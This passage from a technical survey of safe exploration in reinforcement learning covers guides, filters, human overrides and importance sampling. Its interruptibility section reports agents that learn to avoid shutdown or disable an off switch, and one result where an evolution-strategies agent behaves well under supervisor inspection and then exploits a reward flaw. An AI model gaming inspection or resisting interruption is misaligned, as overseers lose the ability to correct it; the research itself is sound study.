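COX-Q's clearest advantage over TQC-ORAC is in data collection, where it had between 31% and 52% as many unsafe events. The test collisions are weaker evidence, because two equally safe policies could easily differ by 21 to 28 in 2,000 runs, and a second training seed might change the order. CAL had the fewest unsafe events during collection in every scenario, so COX-Q's more active exploration did make collection less safe than CAL's, but CAL had more test collisions than COX-Q.

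In overtaking, TQC-ORAC and COX-Q had nearly the same number of collisions, but TQC-ORAC ran out of time in 887 runs, while COX-Q never did. TQC-ORAC collided in 8.7% of its other 1,113 runs, compared with 5% of all runs for COX-Q. Both rates are high partly because other cars in the simulator change lanes instantly, without signalling.

No algorithm met the limit. At the T-junction, COX-Q's 21 collisions come to an average cost of about 0.1 per run, ten times the limit, and its average cost in overtaking was about fifty times the limit. Li and colleagues deliberately set a limit so strict that the agents would exceed it throughout training, which made conflicts between reward and cost more frequent. They also switched off the adjustment based on recent costs, because it would have reduced exploration to nothing. The driving results therefore support COX-Q's way of choosing a direction for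 exploration, but they do not test whether it can keep exploration within a realistic limit.

### When costs are rare

In a set of navigation tasks, a simulated robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding scattered hazards. COX-Q performed about as well on these tasks as versions with ORAC's exploration rule or with no steering. The reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so COX-Q seldom had a conflict to correct.

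The agents nevertheless broke the limit early on, in both training and tests, because their critics underestimated the cost. Li and colleagues conclude that where costs are sparse, this underestimation is the main bottleneck, rather than the exploration rule. COX-Q uses the cost critic to set both the direction and the distance of exploration. If the true expected cost is 12 and the critic estimates 4, an agent with a limit of 10 appears to have 6 left when it is already 2 over. Training makes this worse by favouring actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

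More data would improve the critic, but the missing data are records of the same unsafe events that the limit is meant to prevent.

### Random and learned exploration

How an agent explores also affects how easily we can predict the damage. Suppose a policy is safe when it acts greedily, and exploration only adds random moves at a known rate. The remaining risk depends on whether the environment can tolerate an occasional random move, which is an ordinary engineering question. For the path along the cliff, we could calculate the risk in one line of arithmetic. With the same four actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a dangerous manoeuvre made up of five particular non-greedy moves has a probability of $0.025^5$, or about one in 100 million per attempt.

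An exploration policy that has learned to seek novelty may perform that manoeuvre systematically, over many episodes. If a single learned policy controls both the task and the exploration, there is no separate safe policy to start the calculation from.

This does not make random exploration safe in the usual sense. It can still lead the agent into a trap, and where one wrong move is fatal, a low average risk may not be good enough. Learned exploration also takes different forms. With a novelty bonus, a designer writes the rule for what is worth exploring, and the resulting data improve later episodes. A policy can also explore within an episode because the information helps it finish the task, for example by testing how strong its current opponent is. A designer can adjust a bonus directly, but can influence this exploration within an episode only by changing what the policy learns. The two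 are hard to tell apart in an agent that keeps learning in use, without separate episodes.

Another weakness of exploration within an episode is that it serves whatever goal the policy has already learned, so it may not reveal that the goal is wrong. For example, if designers wanted a policy to reach the end of a maze but it learned to find a green arrow, more skilful exploration will help it find the arrow.

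COX-Q lies between random and fully learned exploration. Its critics determine the direction of exploration, while the KL cap keeps each action distribution close to the target policy's. But the cap applies to each step separately, and a SMARTS episode can contain 240 steps, so small differences can add up to a very different route.

### The price of guaranteed optimality

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which means it can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop that assumption. They study agents that are certain to become optimal in every environment a computer program can describe. In symbols, for every such environment $\nu$,

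$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1},$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened so far, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the value of the agent's policy from there on, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best value still possible. This is a modest standard. An agent stuck in a trap meets it, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, which is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this "No Heaven". Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, there are no more recognisable opportunities to bring it about with more than a negligible probability. For the event "the agent is destroyed", the theorem implies that the agent will either be destroyed or become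 "incapacitated", their term for losing the ability to get itself destroyed.

The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it stopped trying some plan after $n$ attempts, although the opportunity kept returning. Another possible environment is identical to the real one up to that point but gives maximal reward forever after attempt $n+1$. The agent cannot distinguish the two from its experience, so it must try again to be optimal in both. If each attempt at a dangerous plan has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $k$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 37% for 1,000 attempts and 0.005% for 10,000.

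Being "incapacitated" is harmless in some cases. Cohen and colleagues point out that a chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would be much less capable if it could not reach any destructive state.

The theorem applies only to agents guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment, so it does not show that all exploration ends in disaster. COX-Q and the other algorithms in this section have no such guarantee. An agent without the guarantee can weigh the likely benefit of another experiment against its risks and may reasonably stop exploring, though it will then miss some opportunities. The theorem also assumes a single life without resets. One advantage of not deploying the explorer is that it can run in simulation and restart after each crash.

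*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) uses a simpler example to show why an agent needs outside information. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to indicate which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Being able to abstain does not always help either. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) gives the agent a safe option to abstain and proves that if every input is too unlike what the agent knows, the agent still has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.

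A trusted mentor can supply the missing information. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a mentor. The agent asks for help less and less often and, in the limit, performs at least as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove a related result for agents that ask for help in unfamiliar states, provided that what is right in one state is roughly right in similar ones. Their bound on the total shortfall relative to the mentor grows with time $T$ as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the state space. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about four million times as many steps, so the guarantee has little practical use for a robot with many joints and sensors.

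### Learning safety before exploring

The agent can also start exploring with some knowledge of safety. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a policy whose only task is to stay safe, and the agent explores afterwards. They tested this in simulation on a pole balanced on a moving cart and on a drone. In both cases doing nothing leads to failure, so the agent cannot stay safe by stopping.

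Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues first trained the safety policy for 2 to 2.5 million steps to return to a stable state from many different starting positions. They gave it no destination, on the theory that balancing works the same way wherever the agent is going. They then froze it and trained a second policy to reach target positions. The safety policy took over whenever the worst 10% of predicted outcomes looked too risky.

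The second policy trained for 500,000 steps on the cart and a million on the drone. The worst of twelve cart runs had 27 failures, the worst of nine drone runs had 7, and some runs had none. A standard algorithm without the safety policy failed far more often, but on the cart it reached its targets about 98% of the time, compared with 70% for the safer method. Some targets lay close to the edge of the track, where the safety policy kept intervening. On the drone, the two success rates were similar. With stricter settings, the cart didn't fail on any seed but reached few targets.

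This arrangement creates its own off-policy problem. At first the safety policy takes most of the actions, so the second policy learns from data that contains few of its own choices. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues trained several critics and used the lowest value estimate to avoid overestimation.

The number of failures depended heavily on the pretraining. With one pretrained safety policy, the cart never failed on any of three seeds, while with another, the worst run had more than 25 failures. In every cart failure at the main settings, the safety policy had taken over, but too late. In a typical case, its critics disagreed sharply beforehand, a sign that pretraining had covered those situations poorly. Disagreement could therefore serve as an early warning, but Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues have not yet added this to their method. Their safety policy explored in the same simulated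 environments it had trained in, so the tests don't show the effect of moving from a simulator to a real machine.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) do test across that gap in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or from old recordings. It falls back on that policy when the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reaches the limit. They prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. On a real remote-controlled car that had to steer around tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the starting policy's reward over five seeds and stayed within the limit throughout.

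The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe under every model of the environment consistent with the agent's prior knowledge. It also assumes that the agent's uncertainty estimates are reliable and that the environment changes smoothly, with known bounds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) finds that earlier guarantees without a mentor rely on similar conditions, namely a policy known to be safe, costs the agent can observe, and periodic resets. SOOPER also needs resets, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without them as an open problem.

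## When a guide, filter or human takes over during training

Several of the methods above protect the agent during exploration by letting a guide, filter or human override its actions. Each override also changes what the agent learns, because the training data contain the outcome of the substituted action instead of the one the agent chose. If the helper always steps in before an accident, the agent may finish training with no data on the accidents it would have caused.

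A clean training record can therefore mean either that the agent has become safe or that the helper has been preventing its mistakes. A designer has to test the agent alone to find out which, or keep the helper in place after deployment.

### SaGui: a guide that knows the costs but not the task

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) presents SaGui ("safe guide"), a method that trains two policies. The first, the guide, learns in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents are acceptable. It receives a safety cost and a bonus for the distance it moves at each step, so it learns to roam widely within the cost limit. The second, the student, is the policy to deploy, and it then learns the real task in an environment where violations matter. Because the guide is trained without a task reward, one guide can serve many students.

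The guide affects the student's learning through a penalty and through takeovers. The penalty pulls the student towards the guide's behaviour by changing its reward to

$$r_t + \beta \log \pi_G(a_t|s_t),$$

where $\pi_G(a_t|s_t)$ is the probability that the guide would take the same action. With $\beta = 1$, the student loses about 0.1 points for an action the guide takes 90% of the time and 4.6 points for one it takes 1% of the time. The weight $\beta$ is also the weight on the safety cost. It rises while the student's estimated cost is above the limit and falls when the cost is below it, so an unsafe student mostly imitates the guide and a safe one mostly pursues the task.

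Yang and colleagues use a takeover rule they call control-switch. The student starts every episode, and after the first unsafe event the guide acts until the episode ends. The behaviour policy is therefore a mixture of the two, and the student learns off-policy from the guide's transitions. Each policy's transitions go into a separate buffer, and a quarter of the training samples come from the guide's buffer.

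Updates to both the critics and the policy also weight the guide's transitions by importance ratios, clipped to between 0.1 and 2. The student's transitions have a weight of 1. Clipping leaves some of the mismatch between guide and student uncorrected. If the guide takes an action 50 times as often as the student would, the exact ratio is 0.02, but the clipped ratio is 0.1, so that transition gets five times the weight it should have.

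### What the theorem covers

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the source task, where it trained, is also safe in the target task under three conditions:

1. Both tasks have the same actions.
2. The source task's cost limit is no higher than the target task's.
3. A mapping from target states to source states preserves expected cost. If two target states map to the same source state, each action must have the same expected future cost in both.

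The guide's expected cost $Q^c$ then satisfies

$$Q^c_{\text{target}} = Q^c_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{source}} \le d_{\text{target}} .$$

The equality follows from the mapping, and the last inequality follows from the cost limits. In the experiments, the mapping deletes the goal's position from the robot's observations. The guide never used that information, so deleting it does not change the guide's cost.

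The theorem covers neither the student nor the mixture of the two policies. A student that heads for the goal has a higher expected cost when a hazard lies in the way, and a state description without the goal cannot capture that. In the mixture, the guide takes over from wherever the student has led the robot, after the student has already added to the episode's cost. Yang and colleagues warn that a guide may be useless if the costs or the typical sequences of events differ between the two tasks.

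Waiting for a first violation before the guide takes over makes sense only if that violation is tolerable. In the experiments, each unsafe step counted as 1 toward limits of 5, 8 and 25 in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so one more made little difference. If the first violation is a fatal collision, the guide takes over too late. To prevent irreversible harm, a forecast has to trigger the switch, as in Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues' method, and it has to do so early enough to avoid the harm.

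### Testing the student alone

Yang and colleagues tested SaGui in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They used three environments and ten random seeds:

- **Static:** one hazard, with everything in a fixed place.
- **Semi-dynamic:** four hazards and four fragile vases in fixed places, with a goal that moves between episodes.
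- **Dynamic:** eight hazards and a vase, with everything in a new place each episode.

At regular intervals during training, the student also ran alone for 100 episodes, which shows directly whether it is safe without the guide.

Only SaGui with control-switch and a rival method, Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), stayed within the limit throughout training. EGPO had an advantage because its expert had already trained on the target task, but its learned policy was unsafe when tested alone. SaGui with control-switch was the only method whose student was both safe and successful in all three environments. Yang and colleagues credit the penalty, since EGPO's student learned from the expert's demonstrations without one.

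Continuing to train a pretrained safe policy helped much less. It clearly improved results for only one algorithm in one environment, and otherwise made little difference or did harm. A version of SaGui that handed over control on a fixed schedule also did worse than control-switch, and it exceeded the limit during training in the two harder environments.

Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the method and plotted the results for the static environment. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student never learned a safe optimal policy. The guide's data contained too little of what the student itself would do, so caution again reduced coverage. When the student collected all the data, it broke the limit early in training but ended up safe. Replacing the adaptive penalty weight with a fixed or steadily shrinking one slowed learning but did not affect safety.

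All of this depends on having a guide, and the comparison leaves out the interactions needed to train it. Yang and colleagues argue that these interactions can be spread across several students, but for a single task their number could be substantial.

### A teacher that hands over control gradually

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, apply a similar design to changing lanes on a simulated highway. Their cost measures how closely the car follows or precedes another vehicle:

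$$c = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{1.2\,\text{s} \times \text{speed}}\Big).$$

At 20 metres per second, the cost is 0 when the gap is at least 24 metres and 0.5 when it is 12 metres. When the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. The teacher can therefore take over after a near miss, before any collision, which makes this trigger better suited to situations where harm would be serious than one that requires a crash.

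The threshold changes as training goes on:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat r), \quad\text{kept between 0 and a maximum.}$$

Here $\hat r$ is the recent share of steps on which the teacher was in control, and $r^*$ is a reference rate, which worked best at 5%. If the teacher has recently controlled 3% of steps, the threshold $\tau$ rises by 0.01 and the student gets more freedom. But a higher threshold makes takeovers rarer even if the student hasn't improved, so a falling takeover rate is weak evidence of improvement, and the designer needs separate tests.

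Huang and colleagues ran such tests with 100 episodes per seed, but did not state how many seeds they used. These are the results in medium traffic. PPO-Lagrangian is a standard constrained algorithm that learns without a teacher.

| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Crashes | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 16.29 | 1.96 | 75% | 20.26 |
| Teacher alone | 30.37 | 0.25 | 1% | 18.82 |
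| PPO-Lagrangian | 42.54 | 0.68 | 5% | 20.31 |
| EGPO | 44.55 | 0.60 | 3% | 20.66 |
| Trained student | 47.34 | 0.11 | 1% | 21.80 |

The student matched its teacher's crash rate and drove faster, so it did more than imitate the teacher. It crashed 75% less often than PPO-Lagrangian across light, medium and heavy traffic.

Takeovers alone did not produce this result, since the method, like SaGui, penalizes the student for departing from the teacher and uses clipped ratios on the teacher's data. When Huang and colleagues removed both and used a fixed takeover rule, the student crashed in 39% of test episodes in medium traffic. With only the ratios removed, it crashed in 5%, and with only the penalty removed, in 2%.

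The student was less safe in unfamiliar traffic. When the other vehicles replayed recorded trajectories from US Highway 101, it crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 11% for EGPO and 15% for PPO-Lagrangian. Part of the increase may be an artefact, since replayed cars cannot brake to avoid the student. Even so, a crash rate measured in one simulator evidently does not hold in different traffic.

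Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the total reward of the teacher-student mixture can differ from the teacher's. The bound is very loose, and they state that it does not guarantee the agent meets the cost limit. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a student that gives every action at least a 1% chance, the bound rules nothing out unless more than 99.7% of the disagreement between teacher and student occurs in states where the teacher has control.

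### Filters that correct single actions

Other filters correct one action at a time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) divides them into three types. Action replacement swaps a forbidden action for a fallback or a random allowed one. Action projection picks the allowed action closest to the one the agent proposed. Action masking removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. In tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all three types prevented every safety violation, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. The safety guarantees require a model that covers everything the real system might do.

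Filters also distort the data. Projection moves every forbidden action the agent proposes to the edge of the allowed set, so the agent gathers much more experience there than in the interior.

RLPD-GX, a method by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, uses projection. A learner pursues reward with no constraint and proposes an action $a$. A separate module, the Guardian, executes

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{a' \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \|a' - a\|^2 ,$$

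where $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of allowed actions in state $s$. The replay buffer stores only the executed action. When the critic estimates future reward, it also averages over allowed actions alone, rescaling the learner's probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the learner gives 60% probability to a forbidden action, 30% to an allowed action A and 10% to an allowed action B. The critic then uses probabilities of 75% for A and 25% for B. But if B is closer to the forbidden action, the Guardian will execute A 30% of the time and B 70%. Both policies avoid the forbidden action, but the critic evaluates one that the agent does not follow.

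Cai and colleagues tested RLPD-GX on 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of interaction each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, it averaged 3.02, compared with 2.07 for RLPD, the algorithm it extends. They also tested it without the Guardian in six games, and it scored lower in all six. However, they define projection by the distance between actions. Joystick moves are discrete, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that such a distance may not exist for discrete actions.

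The learner would probably not be safe without the Guardian. The learner's policy update samples from all actions, including forbidden ones, and raises the probability of those the critic rates highly. Because the agent never executes a forbidden action, the critic's ratings of these actions depend on older recordings or extrapolation. Even a perfect critic would not make the learner safe, because it estimates reward, not harm. If a forbidden shortcut earns 10 points and the allowed route earns 5, the learner will likely prefer the shortcut, and the Guardian will have to correct it every time.

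The main experiments do not explicitly test the learner with the Guardian switched off. In one safety test, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. It is unclear from the description whether the Guardian was active during this test. Either it was active and the allowed actions included some that counted as violations, or it was off and the learner broke the rules without it.

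*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports collision rates after the filter is removed, in a simulation with three agents and four obstacles. Policies that SAC had trained behind a filter collided in 98.3% of episodes, while policies trained with IQL, which favours actions found in the data, collided in 8.0%. The difference makes sense because the recorded actions were the filter's safe ones, so a policy that stays close to them should act somewhat more safely.

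Adding distillation, which trains the policy to imitate a controller with the filter applied, eliminated collisions in that setting for both algorithms. With 16 agents, a more crowded setting than any in the data, between 2% and 13% of episodes still ended in a collision, compared with all episodes without distillation. Giving more weight to reward raised the rate at which agents reached their goals from 93.2% to 97.9%, but it also increased collisions in the crowded test.

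If the filter stays on after deployment, the agent does not have to be safe on its own. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation while restricting the agent as little as possible, training and deploying with that filter can, in the long run, match the performance of the best safe policy. This guarantee is lost if the designer replaces or loosens the filter after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also considers it critical to use the same filter in both phases, because the policy learns to work with that filter and avoid needless corrections.

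### Why Q-learning can ignore interruptions

When a human overrides an agent, the agent might learn to avoid being overridden. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. Trying to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 points on average, less than sorting, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though its owners would rather it brought in boxes.

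Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. In a state where the agent should be interrupted, it follows an interruption policy $\pi_{\text{INT}}$ with probability $\theta$ and its own policy $\pi$ otherwise:

$$\mu(a|s) = \theta\,\pi_{\text{INT}}(a|s) + (1-\theta)\,\pi(a|s).$$

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, its own policy converges to the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

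Q-learning can meet this definition because its target policy is greedy, so a forced action changes which table entries the agent updates, but not the values they approach. SARSA treats forced actions like any others, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, staying away from such a place is worth 1.8 points. Entering it is worth 2 points without interruptions but less than 1.75 if they occur at least half the time, in which case SARSA learns to stay away. A small change fixes this by having SARSA draw the next action in its update from the agent's own policy after an interruption, instead of using the forced one.

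The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions cannot always succeed. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions sets the probability that an interruption succeeds at step $t$ to $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log t$. After a million steps, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruption signals. Each step is a new draw, so holding the button down for three steps would almost certainly stop the robot, but some emergencies require a faster stop.

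Safe interruptibility is also different from being safe without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward is correct. Suppose a person keeps stopping a robot from driving into people, and the reward leaves out that harm. A safely interruptible robot learns to act as if nobody will stop it, which may mean driving into people, so it still needs a stop button even though it will not resist one.

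### Agents whose actions are modified

Langlois and Everitt show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an algorithm ignores overrides or responds to them does not simply depend on whether it is off-policy or on-policy, although the difference between Q-learning and SARSA might suggest that it does. They extend the Markov decision process with a function $P_A(a|\pi,s)$, the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. The function can describe a filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor inspects an agent before letting it act.

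Langlois and Everitt compare four algorithms. Q-learning ignores the modifications. "Virtual SARSA" is on-policy but also ignores them, because it draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy. "Empirical SARSA" uses the executed next action, so it takes future modifications into account but not the one affecting its current action. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and keep those that earn the most, take every modification into account.

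Their main experiment shows why this matters for safety. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time, at random, it gets the other one. In either, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before a real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The expected rewards below follow from these rules.

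| Policy | Preferred place | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

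Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well during the inspection and exploiting the flaw in the reward afterwards. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it may be preferable because its failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring modifications can also be a mistake. In two small tests adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Q-learning and virtual SARSA left an off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later moves random. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer wants the agent to ignore the switch but take the whisky's effect into account, and no algorithm did both.

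One way to make Q-learning ignore some modifications and plan for others is to log them differently. If the log contains the modified action, Q-learning ignores the modification. If it contains the action the agent intended, Q-learning treats the modification as part of the environment and learns to plan for it. This works when the modification depends only on the agent's action probabilities in the current state, but not for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

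### What to record when something overrides an action

Krasowski and colleagues list four ways to train on a step where the agent's action was overridden. Suppose a driving agent selects an action that would accelerate the car towards a pedestrian, but a filter makes the car brake and nobody is hurt.

| Action used in the update | What the critic learns | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Accelerating here ends safely | The same filter will stay on after deployment |
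| Proposed action, with a penalty | Accelerating here is bad, by the size of the penalty | The agent should learn to need fewer corrections |
| Executed action | Braking here ends safely | Off-policy learning, including cases where the filter will go |
| Both, with a penalty on the proposal | Braking is safe and accelerating is bad | Off-policy learning when the filter will go |

Training on the proposed action without a penalty is dangerous if the filter will later be removed. When the agent proposes accelerating and the filter brakes instead, the results of braking are attributed to accelerating. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action. This avoids the error, but the critic then learns nothing about accelerating, so the agent has to learn about that danger from another source, such as a penalty, imitation of the filter, or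 crashes recorded in a simulator.

A workable rule is to log both the proposed and the executed action at every step, train the reward and cost critics on the executed action, and use the proposed action only with an explicit penalty or label. The exception is a filter that will stay on unchanged in deployment, which the designer can treat as part of the environment. Each record should also include the reward, the cost, the next state, and who or what chose the executed action and why.

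The log should also record the probability of the executed action under the whole behaviour policy, including overrides. In the RLPD-GX example, the learner proposed action B 10% of the time, but after projection the agent executed it 70% of the time. An importance ratio that divided by 0.1 instead of 0.7 would be seven times too large. The exact probability is unknown when the supervisor is human, so the designer has to estimate it from past interventions.

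In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the agent each time the filter stepped in improved training. But such a penalty makes being overridden part of the reward, which gives even a Q-learning agent a reason to avoid it. If the agent cannot influence an automatic filter, it can avoid the penalty only by proposing allowed actions or staying out of situations where the filter steps in. With a human supervisor, it might also hide or disable the off switch. The warehouse robot would have one more reason to stay indoors, even though it does not cause the rain. Override penalties are therefore better suited to filters the agent cannot tamper with than to people it might learn to evade.

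## Reweighting exploratory data to match the deployed policy

If a log includes the probability of every executed action, a designer can use importance sampling, which weights the records by their importance ratios so that the explorer's data stand in for data from the deployed agent.

Suppose an explorer chooses between two actions, A and B, with equal probability, while the target policy picks A 90% of the time. The importance ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B. Ten records with five of each action then count as nine of A and one of B, which matches the target policy's mix.

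### Weighting whole trajectories

An episode is a chain of such choices. Under the target policy $\pi$, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where $p(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state and $P$ gives the environment's transition probabilities. Under the explorer the formula is the same, with $\mu$ in place of $\pi$. Dividing one by the other cancels every term that belongs to the environment and leaves the product of the ratios:

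$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i G_i .$$

Here $G_i$ is the total reward or cost of trajectory $i$. The estimate $\hat V$ is unbiased, meaning its average over many data sets equals the target policy's true value, as long as the data have coverage and the logged probabilities are correct. Computing it doesn't require a model of the environment, but both policies must act in the same environment. If the explorer ran in a simulator and the deployed agent will drive a real car, the transition probabilities do not cancel, and no weighting of actions corrects for the difference.

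Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The ratios in the example average 1, but their mean square is $0.5\times1.8^2 + 0.5\times0.2^2 = 1.64$. Over ten independent steps, the mean square of the weight is $1.64^{10}$, or about 141. Dividing the number of explorer trajectories by this figure gives roughly the number of target-policy trajectories that would provide the same precision. For 1,000 trajectories from the explorer, that is about seven.

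A few trajectories cause most of the trouble. The target policy picks A ten times in a row in 35% of episodes. The explorer does so in about one episode in 1,024, and that trajectory has a weight of 357. A data set of 1,000 trajectories has a 38% chance of not containing it. Munos and colleagues note that the variance can even be infinite. If the example's episodes never ended, the variance would be infinite for any discount factor above about 0.78.

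### Weighting each decision

A cost at the third step cannot depend on what the agent does at the eighth. The later ratios average 1 whatever has happened before, so they add noise to the third step's cost without correcting anything. Per-decision importance sampling leaves them out:

$$\hat V = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}\rho_{i,k}\Big)c_{i,t},$$

where $\rho_{i,k}$ is the ratio at step $k$ of trajectory $i$ and $c_{i,t}$ is the cost at step $t$. This estimate is still unbiased under the same conditions.

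Suppose A always costs 1 and B costs 0, so the target policy's expected undiscounted cost over ten steps is 9. With 1,000 of the explorer's trajectories, the standard error of the estimate is about 3.7 using whole-trajectory weights and 1.1 using per-decision weights. With 1,000 trajectories from the target policy itself, it would be 0.03. Per-decision weights have no advantage when the only outcome comes at the end, as in a hospital record that ends in survival or death, because the last step's weight still includes all ten ratios.

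Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If six of ten one-step records show A, the plain estimate of the cost is 1.08, even though no step can cost more than 1. The self-normalised estimate is 0.93. It always lies within the range of the observed outcomes, but it is biased. With a single record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is the outcome the explorer observed. The bias shrinks as the data grow, and *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) accepts it in exchange for typically lower variance. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) also reports a version that normalises the weights separately at each decision, because this can reduce variance in long clinical records.

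### How clipping lets an unsafe policy pass

The bias from clipping can hide a safety violation. In a one-step example with a cost limit of 0.6, a target policy with a true expected cost of 0.9 should fail. With exact ratios, the estimate is $0.5\times1.8\times1 = 0.9$, and the policy fails. With ratios capped at 1, the estimate is $0.5\times1\times1 = 0.5$, and the policy passes. More data would make the designer more confident in this estimate without correcting the bias.

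Costs are never negative, so capping the ratios in a plain average can only lower the estimated cost, and a policy may look safer than it is. The same cap on a positive reward makes a policy look worse than it is, which is a cautious error. A cap that is harmless for estimating reward may therefore be dangerous for estimating cost, even with the same data and policies.

### Retrace

Munos and colleagues' Retrace clips its ratios and still converges to the target policy's own value. It learns a critic $Q(s,a)$ and corrects it by the critic's errors along a recorded trajectory:

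$$\Delta Q(s_0,a_0) = \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t} c_k\Big)\delta_t, \qquad c_k = \lambda\min\Big(1,\frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{\mu(a_k|s_k)}\Big),$$

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\sum_a \pi(a|s_{t+1})Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t).$$

The numbers $c_k$, called traces (they are not costs), set how much an error at a later step affects the first estimate. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, can shrink them further.

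Clipping does not change the values Retrace converges to, because the error $\delta_t$ needs no importance ratio. It uses the action the explorer took and averages over the next action with the target policy's probabilities. When $Q$ is correct, $\delta_t$ averages zero after every state and action, even when multiplied by a trace. Munos and colleagues prove that, with any traces between zero and the full ratio, each round of exact updates multiplies the largest error in $Q$ by at most $\gamma$, however far apart the two policies are. In the one-step example, Retrace learns that A has a cost of 1 and B has a cost of 0, and weighting these by the target policy's probabilities gives 0.9.

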